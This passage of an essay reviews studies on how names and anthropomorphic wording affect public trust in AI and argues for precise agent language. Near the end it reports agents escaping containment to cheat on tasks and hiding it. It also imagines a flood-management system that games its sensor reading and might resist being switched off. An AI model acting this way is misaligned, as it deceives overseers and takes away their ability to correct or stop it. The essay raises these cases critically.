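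In a second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work, made either by a human manager or by a system with one of six names. Overall, they trusted an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence" and judged it fairer. But "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings of the six names when the system evaluated an employee's phone calls, and the least favourable when it assigned maintenance work. An impressive name therefore doesn't reliably make people trust a system more.

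In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 American participants much more to read. Each answered questions before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. Four of the packets explained either language models or recommendation systems, giving the same facts about each in either human-like or neutral wording. For example, the human-like version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do" where the neutral version mentioned "the mechanisms behind them".

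On twelve of thirteen measures, including whether humans might lose control of AI, the evidence favoured the wording having no effect, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. Human-like wording also did not noticeably shift the blame when Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. This counts against a common worry, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, that talk of a self-driving car's "poor judgment" draws attention away from the company responsible for it.

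Ninety-seven people read a fifth packet, made up of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. It made their opinions of AI's effect on society clearly worse. The result was about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed people's views than if it had not. Confidence in safety testing also fell, but that finding is weaker because the questions were different before and after. Even this packet had no clear effect on whether people expected humans to lose control. The experiment covered a single sitting, so it can't rule out a slow effect from hearing the same words for years.

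What a text says about a system's goals seems to matter much more. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) invented an assistant called Corion and ran four experiments with 2,702 people in all. In the first, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could not turn itself on or act independently. The other half read that it could, and that after a cool breeze it had decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead.

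People who read about the independent Corion rated it about 28 points higher on having a mind, on a scale of 0 to 100, and about 30 points higher on capacity to feel, although the text had not mentioned feelings. They rated AI in general about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale, but were no more willing to support bans on advanced AI. Conversely, in the second experiment, people who read that Corion had sensations and moods rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. Readers apparently assume that goals, feelings and independence go together, so a claim about one can lead them to infer the other two.

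The three studies are consistent if labels matter mainly when people know little else about a system. A single term influenced people who knew nothing more about the system, while changing the verbs in eight pages of explanation did not influence readers. People also responded when told that a system chooses its own goals, but that is information about the system rather than a label. This reading is tentative because the studies measured different things, and none tested "superintelligence" or "transcendence". If it is right, "Super Intelligence" on an agency's website, with no explanation beside it, should affect people more than the same words in a long article. Researchers could test this by adding the term to Langer's list and asking participants whether the system would try to stop someone from switching it off.

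In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like", and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Another 8% compared AI to a robot, with some mentioning the Terminator, and 4% compared it to a genie or another mystical figure. Only 1% (141 people) compared it to a god, though that share grew.

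Over the period, the comparisons became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, while the impression of competence fell by 8%. "Friend", "teacher" and "assistant" became more common, and "computer" and "search engine" less common. People who compared AI to a god or a brain also tended to trust it more, so for these Americans an exalted view of AI went with confidence more than with fear. One participant explained the comparison by saying AI "knows everything", which describes an oracle better than a being with plans for humanity. The survey can't show that the metaphor caused the trust, and it ended before companies began to promise superintelligence so freely.

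### Two ways to be wrong

Describing a tool with words meant for agents can lead people to think it has intentions. Suppose the river town's newspaper reports that "the AI fears a flood on Thursday". Residents might think the forecast printer cares about them and stop checking its record, or they might decide that a machine with fears is too dangerous to keep, and so lose their flood warnings. The mistake also distorts the dispute over whether superintelligence needs goals, because someone who already pictures a transcendent being with desires will think the answer is obviously yes.

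Describing a system as a tool can hide that developers trained it to pursue outcomes. If the council's brochure calls the flood manager "decision-support software", people may not think to ask what it will do when an operator tries to switch it off during a storm, or whether it is protecting the streets from flooding or only the street sensor. Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. "The software malfunctioned" would be a poor description of that, because it leaves out the attempt to hide.

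For systems that developers have trained to act and connected to other computers, the second error is usually more dangerous. Testing a printer for hidden aims wastes some money, but failing to test a flood manager could drown people. Agent words still shouldn't be used for everything, because if the town describes the printer and the manager in the same way, residents can't tell which of them needs watching. It is better to use "seeks" for a system that changes its methods when something blocks it, and to add what it seeks and who trained it to. "The manager seeks a dry sensor reading, because our engineers rewarded it for one" uses agent language, but it also identifies the fault and the people who can correct it.

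We can rewrite the grander sentences the same way. "AI is transcending humanity" could become "OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-6 Astra, that correctly solved 49 of 50 set calculations in theoretical physics, and the company decides what to train its next model to do." This version names the system, the tasks and the people in charge of the change, so a reader can ask about the work it leaves out, such as choosing which calculation is worth doing.

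A believer in transcendence could object that the original was a forecast about AI as a whole, not a report on one model. Then it should be written as a forecast, for instance that if companies keep rewarding models for correct answers, by 2035 a single model will outperform every expert at any task whose results a program can check. Unlike the original, this forecast could turn out to be either true or false. It also leaves open whether the model would have any goals.
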